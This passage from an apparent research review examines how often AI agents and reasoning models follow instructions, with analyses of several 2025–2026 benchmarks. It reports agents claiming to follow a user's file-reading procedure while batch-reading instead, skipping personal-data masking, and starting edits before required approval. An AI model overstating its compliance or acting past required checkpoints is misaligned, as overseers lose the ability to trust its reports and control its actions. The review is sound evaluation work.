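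McMillan also tested both Opus models in a deliberately unfavourable set-up, with the rule in the middle of the file and a contradiction of it in a second file. Compliance rose by 2.8 points for Opus 4.6 and fell by 0.8 for Opus 4.7, but neither change was distinguishable from chance.

All of these models are now out of date. According to *3DCodeEdit* (2026), Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and version 5.5 of both by the end of September. The particular percentages probably don't carry over to the newer models, since they differed so much between models released within weeks of each other.

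### What the experiment leaves open

McMillan never varied the rule's wording, so the experiment does not test the strong claim, and wording could still matter more than the task. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) later found a 54-point spread between four wordings of a similar rule on one newer model.

The sidebar refactor was the only task that changed existing code, but it also differed from the dashboard in other ways, including the subject matter, the number of files and the proportion of small helper functions. Any of these could have caused the gap, so McMillan explicitly declines to conclude that agents follow rules less often when they change existing code than when they write new code.

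Five tasks on website code are also a narrow sample of programming. McMillan did not include debugging, code review, library upgrades or any language other than TypeScript. Single-request sessions are simpler than ordinary use, in which a developer and an agent may exchange many messages. In a long exchange, Claude Code may summarise the earlier conversation or reload the configuration file, and either could affect how compliance changes over the session.

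Finally, the rule is trivial to follow. Adding a comment takes a few characters and doesn't interfere with the task. After accounting for the task, McMillan found no detectable link between compliance and the share of tests the code passed. Running a slow test suite before reporting completion would take time and effort away from the task, so compliance with a rule requiring it could be lower or vary more between tasks. Agents followed the marker rule about two-thirds of the time, which may also be unusual. In real projects, Voria and colleagues found a sharp split between instructions that agents followed consistently and those they never followed.

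## Rules about reasoning and step-by-step work on easy and hard problems

McMillan's coding tasks differed in subject, size and kind of work, so the experiment can't show whether agents drop rules more often when the work is harder. Mathematics and science questions allow a more direct test because existing question sets range from primary school to national competition level. Kwon and colleagues used five of these sets for ReasonIF, their October 2025 benchmark of rules about reasoning.

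### The same rules on easy and hard questions

ReasonIF has 300 questions, each with one rule. It takes 53 to 73 questions from each of GSM8K (primary-school word problems), ARC-Challenge (school science), AMC and AIME (two levels of American mathematics competition) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The six rules are to reason in a particular language, stay under a word limit, finish with a set disclaimer, write in JSON (a structured data format), use only capital letters, and avoid commas. Software checks whether the model follows each rule.

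Kwon and colleagues drew the rule for each question at random, so every question set got the same mix of rules on average. This makes differences in compliance easier to attribute to the questions. If most competition problems had come with the JSON rule and most school problems with the language rule, compliance would have been lower on the competition problems regardless of their difficulty.

Any one draw can still produce an uneven mix of rules. A set of 55 questions should get about nine language rules but could easily get six or twelve. DeepSeek-R1 always followed the language rule and never followed the JSON or capital-letter rules, so three extra language rules could raise its compliance on a set by about 5 percentage points. An uneven draw would affect all six models because they received the same 300 question-rule pairs.

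Base rates may also differ between the sets. Short traces are more likely than long ones to contain no commas even without a rule, which favours easy questions. Kwon and colleagues controlled the base rate only for the word limit, which they set separately for each question set using the traces of GPT-OSS-120B. That model's traces were usually the shortest of the six models', so the 20% baseline for ignoring the limit applies only to it. The language rule also has a high base rate. A model that always reasoned in English would score 27%, because the rule asked for English in 14 of 52 cases.

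On average, the models followed rules about their reasoning 15.6% of the time in the trace and 57.3% of the time in the main response, where they had to write out their reasoning and apply the rule to it. None of the models ever followed the JSON or capital-letter rule in its trace. GPT-OSS-120B was clearly able to write JSON, since it followed the JSON rule 75% of the time in the response.

### How closely compliance tracks difficulty

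Kwon and colleagues used accuracy as a measure of difficulty. For each model, they calculated the linear correlation between its accuracy on the five question sets and its compliance in the trace. The average correlation was 0.784 out of a maximum of 1, so models tended to follow the rules less often on the sets where they got fewer answers right.

| Model | Correlation | Correlation after controlling for trace length |
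|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Each model's correlation is based on only five points, one per question set. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only two of the six do. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3's correlation runs from about −0.08 to 0.99. The fact that all six correlations are positive is more persuasive, but they are not independent because the models were tested on the same questions and rules.

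Harder questions also lead to longer traces, which give a model more chances to break a rule about commas or capitals. Kwon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with trace length held constant. They conclude that length does not explain the link, because all the correlations stayed positive. But the average correlation fell to 0.62, and most of the correlation disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Five question sets are too few to separate the effects of length and difficulty with any confidence.

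Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because another factor could lower both accuracy and compliance. For example, Kwon and colleagues stopped every output at 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words). A trace cut off at this limit has neither an answer nor a closing disclaimer, so the question counts as wrong and the disclaimer rule as broken.

Finally, the correlation doesn't measure how much compliance falls. GPT-OSS-20B has the highest correlation, but it followed the rules in only 11% of traces overall, so its compliance could not fall by much.

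### Compliance in the main response

Compliance on hard questions may fall further in the main response than in the trace. Qwen3's compliance was 69.8 points higher in the response than in the trace on GSM8K, but only 26.2 points higher on AIME. If trace compliance was no higher on AIME than on GSM8K, as the positive correlation suggests, response compliance must have fallen by at least 43.6 points. For example, if trace compliance was 25% on GSM8K and 15% on AIME, response compliance would have fallen from about 95% to 41%.

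Compliance in the trace had less room to fall, since Qwen3 averaged only 25% there. Difficulty therefore matters even to users who never see a trace. However, some of the drop may come from runs that reached the token limit before the model wrote a response, which would count as broken rules.

### Longer reasoning and more work

Models also followed rules less often on harder problems in an earlier benchmark, MathIF. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. It consists of 420 mathematics problems, each with one, two or three rules about the response. They tested 23 open models in May 2025. Average compliance was lower on the four harder problem sets, especially AIME, than on GSM8K. The best model, Qwen3-14B, followed all the rules on only 50.7% of the problems.

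Fu and colleagues also tested whether training a model to reason makes it follow rules less often. Qwen2.5-7B followed all its rules on 67 of the 420 problems before such training and on 33 after training on long worked solutions, while its average score on mathematics tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1%. For three other models, the drop was at most nine problems, or about 2 percentage points. Compliance fell fairly consistently across models, but only one showed a large drop.

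Compliance was also lower in responses with longer reasoning, but this is weak evidence on its own because harder problems lead to longer reasoning. Fu and colleagues therefore ran a second test on GSM8K in which they made a small DeepSeek model continue each time it was about to stop reasoning. The more often they did this, the fewer rules the model followed. The problems stayed the same, so difficulty can't explain the decline, although a model that is made to continue after it has finished may behave unusually. Repeating the rule at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

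The effect also appeared outside mathematics. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, asked models to reason step by step before answering ordinary writing requests with format rules. Compliance fell in 13 of 14 models, from 75.2% to 59.0% for Llama-3-8B but only from 90.6% to 90.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) varied the amount of work instead. The prompts began with a writing request and a format rule, and some also included arithmetic problems after these. The table shows the compliance rate by number of problems added.

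| Model | None | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86.1% | 83.6% | 71.1% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.3% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.9% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 70.4% |

Adding five problems lowered compliance by 17 to 20 points in every model, but in two of the models, adding three lowered it less than adding one did. Some of the failures may also come from reasonable readings of the prompt. If the rule is to end with a set phrase, and the prompt asks for an essay and then some arithmetic, a model might put the phrase at the end of the essay, before the arithmetic, which Mittal's checker would count as a failure. DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with this kind of rule fell by 50 points with one added problem, although Mittal had only six such prompts.

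### Whether newer models do better

Without special training, models still rarely follow rules about their reasoning traces. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ReasonIF on two further models in November 2026. Qwen3-32B followed the rules in 13% of traces and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni in 8%. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, no frontier model scored above 15.4% on a similar test, and compliance fell as reasoning got longer.

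Training models on the rules themselves works much better than it did in 2025. When Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples, compliance in the reasoning trace rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. Training on a further 715 examples raised compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%. Yakovleva and colleagues raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 13% to 97% and Nemotron's from 8% to 96%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on olympiad-level problems, tested without any rule, fell only from 61% to 59%.

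The gains carried over only partly to new rules. The same version of Qwen3-32B followed three rules about how to structure its reasoning, not used in training, 34% of the time, up from 2%. Another version of the training reached 68% compliance on these rules but only 87% on the original six.

Yakovleva and colleagues don't report compliance by difficulty, but an overall rate of 97% limits how large the difference can be. AIME problems make up about a fifth of ReasonIF, so even if every failure were on AIME, compliance there would still be about 85%. Training has therefore removed most of the effect that difficulty could have on compliance with these six rules. It is unclear whether difficulty still matters for unfamiliar rules, where compliance is much lower.

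The same study shows that features of a task other than its difficulty also affect compliance. Before training, Qwen3-32B followed the word limit in 0% of traces on ReasonIF and 81% on a set of general prompts. It followed the language rule more often on ReasonIF (44%) than on the general prompts (5%). The word limit may have been easier to meet on the general prompts.

For rules about the response, more reasoning now appears to help. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations with up to three format rules, all of which the last reply had to follow. Turning reasoning on raised the share of replies that followed every rule from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B and from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort.

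This is the opposite of what Fu and colleagues and Li and colleagues found in 2025, but the tests differ. In ComplexIF, the requests are mostly ordinary and the rules are the hard part, so a model can use its reasoning to plan and check the format. In MathIF, the model also has to solve a math problem. Xu and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of the underlying request, so their results can't show whether newer models still follow rules less often on hard problems.

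### Being unable to follow a procedure

A model can fail at a procedure because it does not follow the steps or because it can't carry them out correctly. A model that skips a check it could have done has not complied, but one that works through all ninety-five steps of a calculation has complied even if it makes a multiplication error at step 40. Both failures can produce a wrong answer, so lower accuracy on long procedures does not necessarily mean lower compliance.

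*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step was a single operation on earlier results, such as adding the first two numbers or multiplying the sum by the second number. The models were instructed to execute every step in order. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones.

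Small calculation errors could produce much of this fall without any change in compliance. A model that gets each step right 98.3% of the time, independently, would complete 95 steps correctly only 20% of the time. Accuracy was also 34.7 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, although the instructions and the numbers of steps were the same. Some of the multiplication procedures produced numbers with more than 190 digits, and failing to calculate these exactly reflects a limit on ability.

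Other results look more like a failure to follow the steps. Between the shortest and longest procedures, the share of outputs with exactly the right number of labelled steps fell by 57 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 54 points for Qwen3-4B, mostly because more outputs had too few steps. The share of outputs with a readable answer also fell by an average of about 25 points across the models. A missing answer is hard to classify because the model may have stopped early, run out of space or failed to use the required format.

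Counting the steps in the output doesn't reliably measure compliance here, because the prompt's instructions conflict. Models must show all intermediate steps, but the output must contain only the final answer in tags. GPT-OSS-120B often followed the second instruction and broke the first by giving the answer without any steps, and it had the highest accuracy of all 15 models, at 60%. Panda and colleagues also tested only open models without external tools, so the results don't show how well an agent with a calculator would do.

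A tester can separate the two kinds of failure by recording each step as well as the final answer. If a step is present but has the wrong value, the model failed to execute it. If a step is missing, the tester can give the model that step on its own. A model that then succeeds can do the step, but it may still be unable to keep track of it within a long procedure. Reminders can also help separate the two, since a model that complies after a reminder was able to do so. In Mittal's experiment, compliance was 90% to 100% when the prompt highlighted the rule and repeated a reminder at the end. But these prompts also left out the original writing request, so the reminder may not fully explain the high compliance.

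A model's writing about a rule is a poor guide to either kind of failure. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that Qwen3's reasoning contained material relevant to rules that call for planning, but the reasoning's relevance had almost no correlation with compliance (about 0.02).

A model can also perform a check without doing it well. Yakovleva and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to draft a response, review the draft against the user's requirements and revise it if the review found a problem. Before the training, the model never completed this procedure when asked to, but afterwards it did so in 92% of responses. However, of the 631 first drafts that broke a requirement, the model flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions fixed the problem. A scorer who checked only whether the review was present would have rated the model highly for compliance.

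## Which kinds of procedure models keep and which they skip

Compliance also depends on what a rule requires. In Shin's May 2026 paper, which describes the auditor's fifty files, average compliance ranged from 0% to 97% across five procedures. The paper covers 13 experiments and 2,031 sessions, which Shin scored mainly from tool-call logs and released as a benchmark called BS-Bench.

### Five procedures and six models

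Each procedure came with its own task:

- File reading: read each file individually.
- Interleaved reporting: read a file, report the findings, then go on to the next.
- Cross-reference: read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict.
- Privacy first: find the personal data, mask it, then analyse the documents.
- Audit trail: record a reason for each decision.

The table gives each model's compliance rate, with the procedures in order of average compliance.

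| Model | Audit trail | Interleaved reporting | Cross-reference | Privacy first | File reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 90% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 52% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 88% | 86% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
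| Average | 97% | 63% | 20% | 4% | 0% |

The cross-reference, privacy-first and audit-trail procedures each had 300 sessions, 50 per model, with material from medicine, law, education, finance and engineering. The models largely agreed on the last two. All six nearly always recorded their reasons, but none masked personal data first in more than 12% of sessions.

The averages for cross-reference and interleaved reporting are less useful because compliance varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 always followed the cross-reference procedure, while the other five models averaged 4%, which gives an overall average of 20%. On interleaved reporting, compliance ranged from 0% for Llama to 100% for Claude.

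The availability of a faster tool doesn't fully explain the low rates. In the file-reading task, agents could use a batch tool that covered all the files in one call. The privacy task had no batch tool, so agents could break the rule only by skipping a step or changing the order, yet they failed to mask the data first in 96% of sessions.

Coding agents have similar trouble with the order of steps. In at least 15 of the 32 reviews in *AgentLens*, the agent skipped or merged steps, started editing or testing before it had approval, or failed to stop at a required checkpoint. One agent jumped from Step 2 to Step 8.

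### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the task

The main objection to Shin's comparison is that every task had its own rule. The privacy task and the audit trail task differ in the work, the requirement and the available tools, so the table can't show even that compliance with the same rule differs between tasks. It shows only that models comply far more often in some combinations of task and rule than in others.

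To separate the effect of the rule from that of the task, a tester would need to try the same rule on different tasks. For example, they could ask agents to record a reason for each decision both when reading the fifty files and when analysing the documents with personal data. If agents did so 95% of the time on both tasks, the rule would explain the high rate, but if they did so 95% of the time on one and 30% on the other, the task would matter too.

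File reading and interleaved reporting come closest to a fair comparison, because both require the agent to go through files one at a time. Interleaved reporting also requires a written report after each file, and five of the six models went from 0% compliance on file reading to at least 50% on interleaved reporting. Requiring a visible output at each step may therefore help, but the report also makes reading one file at a time a more natural way to do the work.

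Shin also doesn't report how often agents record their reasons without being told to. Models often explain their decisions unprompted, so much of the 97% could be ordinary behaviour. The missing base rate matters less for the privacy rule, because if the agents received that rule and followed it only 4% of the time, the rule can't have raised average compliance by more than 4 percentage points.

### Whether the agents received the file-reading rule

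The 0% for file reading is Shin's most prominent result, but it may also be a base rate. It matches an experiment in which each model went through 50 files under four prompt versions, with ten sessions per version. The rates below are the average share of files the agent read individually.

| Model | Plain: "check these files" | Urgency: "deadline tomorrow" | Authority: "as a senior auditor" | Override: "do NOT batch read" |
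|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Shin quotes only "check these files" from the plain prompt and doesn't print any of the prompts in full, so the paper doesn't show whether the plain version told agents to read each file individually.

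Some of the results suggest that the plain prompt included the rule. In at least 90% of sessions with that prompt, the agent claimed to follow the user's procedure, which would be strange if the user had not given one. The authority and urgency prompts also raised compliance sharply, although the parts Shin quotes don't mention how to read the files. This makes more sense if all four versions shared an instruction that Shin doesn't quote. But the override prompt is the only version whose quoted text states the rule, which would be redundant if every version already included it.

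If the plain prompt contained the rule, the agents broke it in all 60 sessions, usually while claiming to follow it. If it didn't, the 0% compliance rate shows only that these models read files in batches by default, and an explicit instruction not to do so raised compliance by at least 90 percentage points in four of the six models. The agents' claims make it somewhat more likely that the plain prompt contained the rule, but the evidence is too thin to treat the 0% as a measure of rule-breaking.

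The other three columns are informative under either interpretation. The files and the task stayed the same, yet Claude's compliance was 31% with the authority prompt and 100% with the other two. GPT-4o read 62% of files individually when the prompt mentioned a senior auditor, but none when the prompt explicitly prohibited batch reading. Mentioning a deadline raised compliance in every model, even though batch reading is faster.

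Such large differences between prompts for the same task don't support the strong claim that the task matters more than the wording. They don't refute it either, because the prompts differ in more than wording. A deadline adds new information, and the override prompt may add a requirement.

Shin reports that framing (the choice among the four versions) explained 35.8% of the variance in compliance, and the rule's placement explained 8.9%. In the placement experiment, compliance was lowest when the rule appeared in a tool's description (26%) and highest when Shin repeated it in several places (65%). The figure for framing is high largely because every model scored zero with the plain prompt. If that prompt lacked the rule, part of the 35.8% measures whether agents received the rule at all.

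### Removing the batch tool and correcting the agent

Shin also removed the batch tools to test whether agents would read files individually if they had no alternative. Average compliance across three models rose from 0% to 74.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama reached only 24%.

This is closer to enforcement than to compliance, because an agent without a batch tool has to read files individually or leave them unread. Shin suggests that Llama's low rate may reflect a built-in preference for delegation. But Llama no longer had a tool to delegate to, and the rate is the share of all files read individually, so it presumably left about three-quarters of the files unread even with the shortcut blocked.

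In another experiment, Shin sent the agent a single correcting message partway through the session. The agent then complied in all 30 sessions that had started with the plain prompt, so the models were able to follow the procedure. If the plain prompt had contained the rule, this shows that one reminder can repair a failure. Otherwise, the correction gave the agent the rule for the first time, and the result shows only that agents follow a clear instruction when they get one.

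Over 120 sessions, whether the batch tool's reports were honest or deceptive made no detectable difference to how often agents used it. An auditor therefore can't count on an agent to abandon a shortcut that gives bad results.

Shin also checked whether the 0% compliance was an accident of the set-up. Compliance stayed at 0% in 45 sessions across three settings for the randomness of the model's output, and in 45 more with medical, legal and educational material. It also made no difference whether the batch tool's description was neutral or emphasised efficiency, but that check is weak because promoting the tool could not have lowered compliance below zero. None of these checks shows whether the plain prompt contained the rule.

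Training helped only partly. In a pilot of 24 sessions, Shin fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on examples of agents following the procedure. The models then chose the right tool 67% of the time but never completed the whole procedure.

All of these models are now out of date, and some already were when the paper appeared, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

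### What the two theorems establish

Shin offers two mathematical results to explain why agents claim more compliance than they deliver, and why readers don't notice. Both results are weaker than Shin's summary, which describes the gap as "structurally inevitable" and undetectable from text.

The first theorem concerns training from human preferences, in which people compare a model's responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. It makes three assumptions:

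1. The user cares about what the agent does.
2. The training reward depends only on what the agent writes.
3. The same text can accompany different actions.

If one agent opens all fifty files individually, another makes a single batched call, and both write the same summary, they earn the same reward. In that case, training gives the model no reason to prefer opening the files individually.

Shin then concludes that agents will, on average, claim more compliance than they deliver, but this doesn't follow. A reward that ignores actions favours neither the shortcut nor the proper procedure, so a gap arises only if something else pushes agents towards shortcuts. Shin adds this at the last step of the proof, by supposing that training fills the text with promises while the agent takes whichever actions require the least effort. That may well be true, but it is an additional assumption about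 how models behave. As Shin acknowledges, the second listed assumption also fails if developers reward a model for its actions.

The theorem by itself also does not predict which procedures agents will skip. It applies equally to masking personal data, where compliance was 4%, and to recording reasons, where it was 97%. To explain the difference, Shin proposes that written reasons make a response look more helpful and so earn reward, while masking data first does not. This hypothesis is reasonable, but none of the experiments measured or varied the reward.

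In the second theorem, Shin argues that no reader can judge compliance reliably from text alone. Shin divides the agent's behaviour into a part that the text predicts and a remainder assumed to be statistically independent of the text.

For a yes-or-no verdict, this assumption is much stronger than it looks. Suppose that agents complied in 90% of sessions where the text gives a specific finding for every file, and in 20% of sessions where it gives a vague summary. Count compliance as 1 and non-compliance as 0, and subtract the predicted rate to get the remainder:

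| Text | Predicted rate | Remainder if the agent complied | Remainder if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific findings | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Vague summary | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

The possible remainders differ between the two kinds of text, so the remainder isn't independent of the text. It would be independent only if every text implied the same chance of compliance, which means that the text was useless as evidence from the start. (The one exception is text that reveals compliance perfectly, which leaves no remainder.)

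If the same text can accompany both compliance and non-compliance, no reader can always tell from the text whether the model complied. But in this example, a reader who trusted the specific reports and distrusted the vague ones would judge 90% of the specific reports and 80% of the vague ones correctly. Reports can't replace a log, but they can help decide which sessions to check first.

### What the raters could tell from text

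Experiments can test how much readers can infer in practice. Shin's nine raters read 29 sessions, and their majority recognised none of the 15 compliant ones. Agreement among the raters was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shin excluded a tenth rater who had information about the agents' tool use.

The raters recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Guessing would normally have done better, which suggests that they were reluctant to call any session compliant. A more trusting group could have recognised many of the compliant sessions, but could also have passed many that broke the rule. The result therefore reflects the raters' suspicion as well as how little they could tell from the text.

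The AI judges were generally no more accurate than a strategy of calling every session compliant, which would have been right for 15 of the 29 (52%). The judges averaged 40–53%, and the best result was 60%, so comparing them with random guessing makes them look more capable than they were. Programs that read the tool-call logs were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to decide between compliant and noncompliant. This supports relying on logs, although the raters were not experts, and people with auditing experience might do better.

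### Countable rules and rules about conduct

Rules also differ in how easily someone can check them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (September 2026) examines a GPT-4o agent that guided people through four sessions of reflection on their careers. The researchers coded 17,930 turns of conversation by 185 participants and the agent, using AI annotators they had tested against human coders.

They distinguish countable rules, such as a limit on reply length, from rules about conduct, such as being gently challenging. They report that the agent followed only rules that a reader could check from the output, and none of the rules about conduct.

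The study ran two rounds with the same model but different system prompts. When a rule appears in only one prompt, the other round shows roughly how often the model behaves that way without the rule.

| Behaviour | First prompt | Rate | Second prompt | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply of at most two sentences | Avoid long responses | 24% | Keep to one or two sentences | 72% |
| Giving advice | Offer suggestions | 20% | Not mentioned | 8% |
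| Several questions in one turn | Ask only one at a time | 39% | No such rule listed | 42% |
| Praise or reassurance | Don't overdo it | 84% | Don't validate automatically | 52% |
| Challenging the participant | Not requested | 1.1% | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% |

The clearest result is that instructing the agent to ask challenging questions had no visible effect. It challenged participants in about 1% of its turns whether or not the prompt asked it to. In the second round, 55% of participants finished the programme without being challenged once. Human coders agreed with each other less about what counted as a challenge than about anything else, but the rate would still be very low even if the annotators had missed most of the challenges.

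The other rules divide less clearly, because some countable rules failed. The agent asked several questions at once in about 40% of turns, whether or not a rule prohibited it. Only 7% of sessions in the first round reached the required minimum of fifteen participant responses, although that depended partly on how long people were willing to continue.

One rule about conduct may also have had some effect. Praise fell from 84% of turns to 52% when the prompt used firmer language, but the participants also changed between rounds, from students to a national sample, so the prompt may not be the cause.

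It is also harder to tell when an agent has broken a rule about conduct. "Do not be overly agreeable" sets no limit, so praise in half of all turns might or might not violate it. There is stronger evidence that the agent broke another part of the same prompt, which told it not to validate everything automatically. Its praise looks automatic because it varied so little with what participants said. The agent praised 48–57% of their turns whether they were exploring options, describing a problem, revising a plan or giving a very short answer. The rate rose to 67% only after they committed to something.

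Though passive in other respects, the agent did press participants for decisions. Its script required it to have them choose a goal, an obstacle and a plan, and in the second round it asked for such decisions about ten times per participant. When someone declined to choose, it almost always asked again. So it could follow an instruction to press people, at least when the instruction was attached to a specific step in the script.

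The audit also provides weak evidence that the task matters. The agent departed from its rules most in the third session, where it had to collect three planned steps with four details for each. It often asked several questions at once and requested a commitment in the same turn. The model and core instructions were the same in every session, but every participant did the activities in the same order, so the difference could come from the order rather than the heavier work.

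### Whether prohibitions fade faster than requirements

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) argues that models gradually stop following prohibitions during a long session but continue to follow requirements. If so, an operator who saw an agent adding a required label to every message could wrongly conclude that it was also following its prohibitions.

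The April 2026 study ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the agent investigated a fictional server failure over 5 to 25 turns. In turn 2, it read a policy file with eight format rules: five prohibitions and three requirements. At the end, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the response against all eight rules.

Results for individual rules are available for only four models. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, followed almost every rule throughout. The table shows how the other three models' compliance changed between the shortest and longest sessions, in the version of the experiment without extra tool descriptions.

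| Rule | Type | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | Prohibition | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | Prohibition | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | Prohibition | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | Prohibition | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Never use "however" | Prohibition | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
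| End with an audit tag | Requirement | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | Requirement | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | Requirement | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Most of the decline comes from the prohibition on bullet points. The headline drop in compliance with prohibitions, from 73% to 33% by turn 16, covers only Mistral and bullet points. Mistral also used code blocks more in longer sessions, but the models followed most of the other prohibitions nearly all the time. Compliance with requirements wasn't always high either, as Qwen usually left out the audit tag, even in short sessions.

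Gamage reports a statistically significant difference between prohibitions and requirements in all three models and counts all three as support. But the test compares how often the models broke each type of rule, without asking whether compliance declined, and in two of the models the difference goes the wrong way. Averaging the rates in the paper's tables over all session lengths, with and without the extra tool descriptions, gives these failure rates:

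| Model | Prohibitions broken | Requirements broken |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 17% | 2% |
| Nemotron 120B | 11% | 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 17% | 23% |

Only Mistral broke prohibitions more often. A separate test of whether compliance with prohibitions declined faster than compliance with requirements gave modest evidence for Mistral (p = 0.040) and stronger evidence for Nemotron, but much of Nemotron's difference arose because its compliance with requirements improved as sessions got longer. Gamage could not estimate the effect reliably for Qwen.

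The bullet-point result may reflect the models' habits more than how they handle prohibitions in general. Models often use bullet points when summarising an incident, but they have little reason to write "however". Gamage did not run the task without the rules, so the base rates are unknown, and the prohibitions the models followed may be ones they would rarely have broken anyway. This would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that models do worse on rules that go against their defaults.

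The scoring also makes prohibitions easier to break. One bullet point anywhere in a long summary counts as a failure, while one incident number anywhere counts as a success. If summaries got longer in later turns, prohibitions would fail more often even if the model was equally careful with every line. Gamage acknowledges that the study doesn't adjust for response length.

Requirements have a further advantage in a long session, because each message the model begins with "STATUS:" becomes an example it can copy later. Avoiding a bullet point leaves no such example, but mistakenly writing one does, and may lead to more. Gamage considers this explanation and can't separate it from the preferred one, that the model attends less to the policy file as the conversation grows.

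Gamage extends the argument to security, where many important rules are prohibitions, such as never revealing passwords. The experiment didn't test any such rules. Gamage chose format rules partly because safety training doesn't cover them, so the results may not apply to rules that it does cover. Gamage also recommends repeating prohibitions periodically, but no experimental condition included such reminders.

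A later replication with DeepSeek V4 Pro found the opposite pattern. The researchers registered their analysis plan in May 2026, before collecting data, and ran 1,800 sessions on this question. At turn 10, the model followed requirements 0% of the time and prohibitions 39% of the time. The researchers contrast this 39-point gap with a 67-point gap in the other direction for Mistral, but the Mistral figure comes from Gamage's results at turn 16. At turn 10, Mistral's gap was 47 points.

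The replication is good evidence that requirements don't always outlast prohibitions. It isn't evidence that prohibitions generally outlast requirements, because a rate of 0% could mean that this model ignored those particular requirements from the start. The filler conversation also repeated some of the rules' vocabulary, which may have reminded the model of them and hidden any decline in compliance. A more direct test would phrase the same rule as a requirement ("open each file individually") and as a prohibition ("never read files in batches"), and compare how well the model follows each version over a long session.

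## How much the wording and placement of a rule matter

The best evidence against the strong claim is the November 2026 experiment by Tsuchida and colleagues. They phrased one rule in four ways, including as a requirement and as a prohibition, and the phrasing alone changed one model's compliance by 54 percentage points.

### One rule in four styles

The rule, which is nearly the same as McMillan's, tells the agent to put the comment "# @tracked" directly below the opening line of every Python function it adds or changes. Tsuchida and colleagues added the rule to the end of the developers' configuration file in 86 coding tasks from 10 real projects and left the rest of each file unchanged. In the table, [marker] stands for the comment and its position, which were the same in all four versions.

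| Style | Wording |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Add [marker] to every Python function you add or modify. |
| Explanatory | The prescriptive sentence, plus a reason: the project's audit system relies on the comment to find functions that an agent has touched. |
| Conditional | If you add or modify a Python function, add [marker]. |
| Prohibitive | Never add or modify a Python function without [marker]. |

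Each agent did every task three times with each wording. A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment. The researchers left out the 6–7% of sessions in which the agent changed no functions.

| Model | Harness | Prescriptive | Explanatory | Conditional | Prohibitive | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% | 13.8 |
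| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% | 54.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3 |

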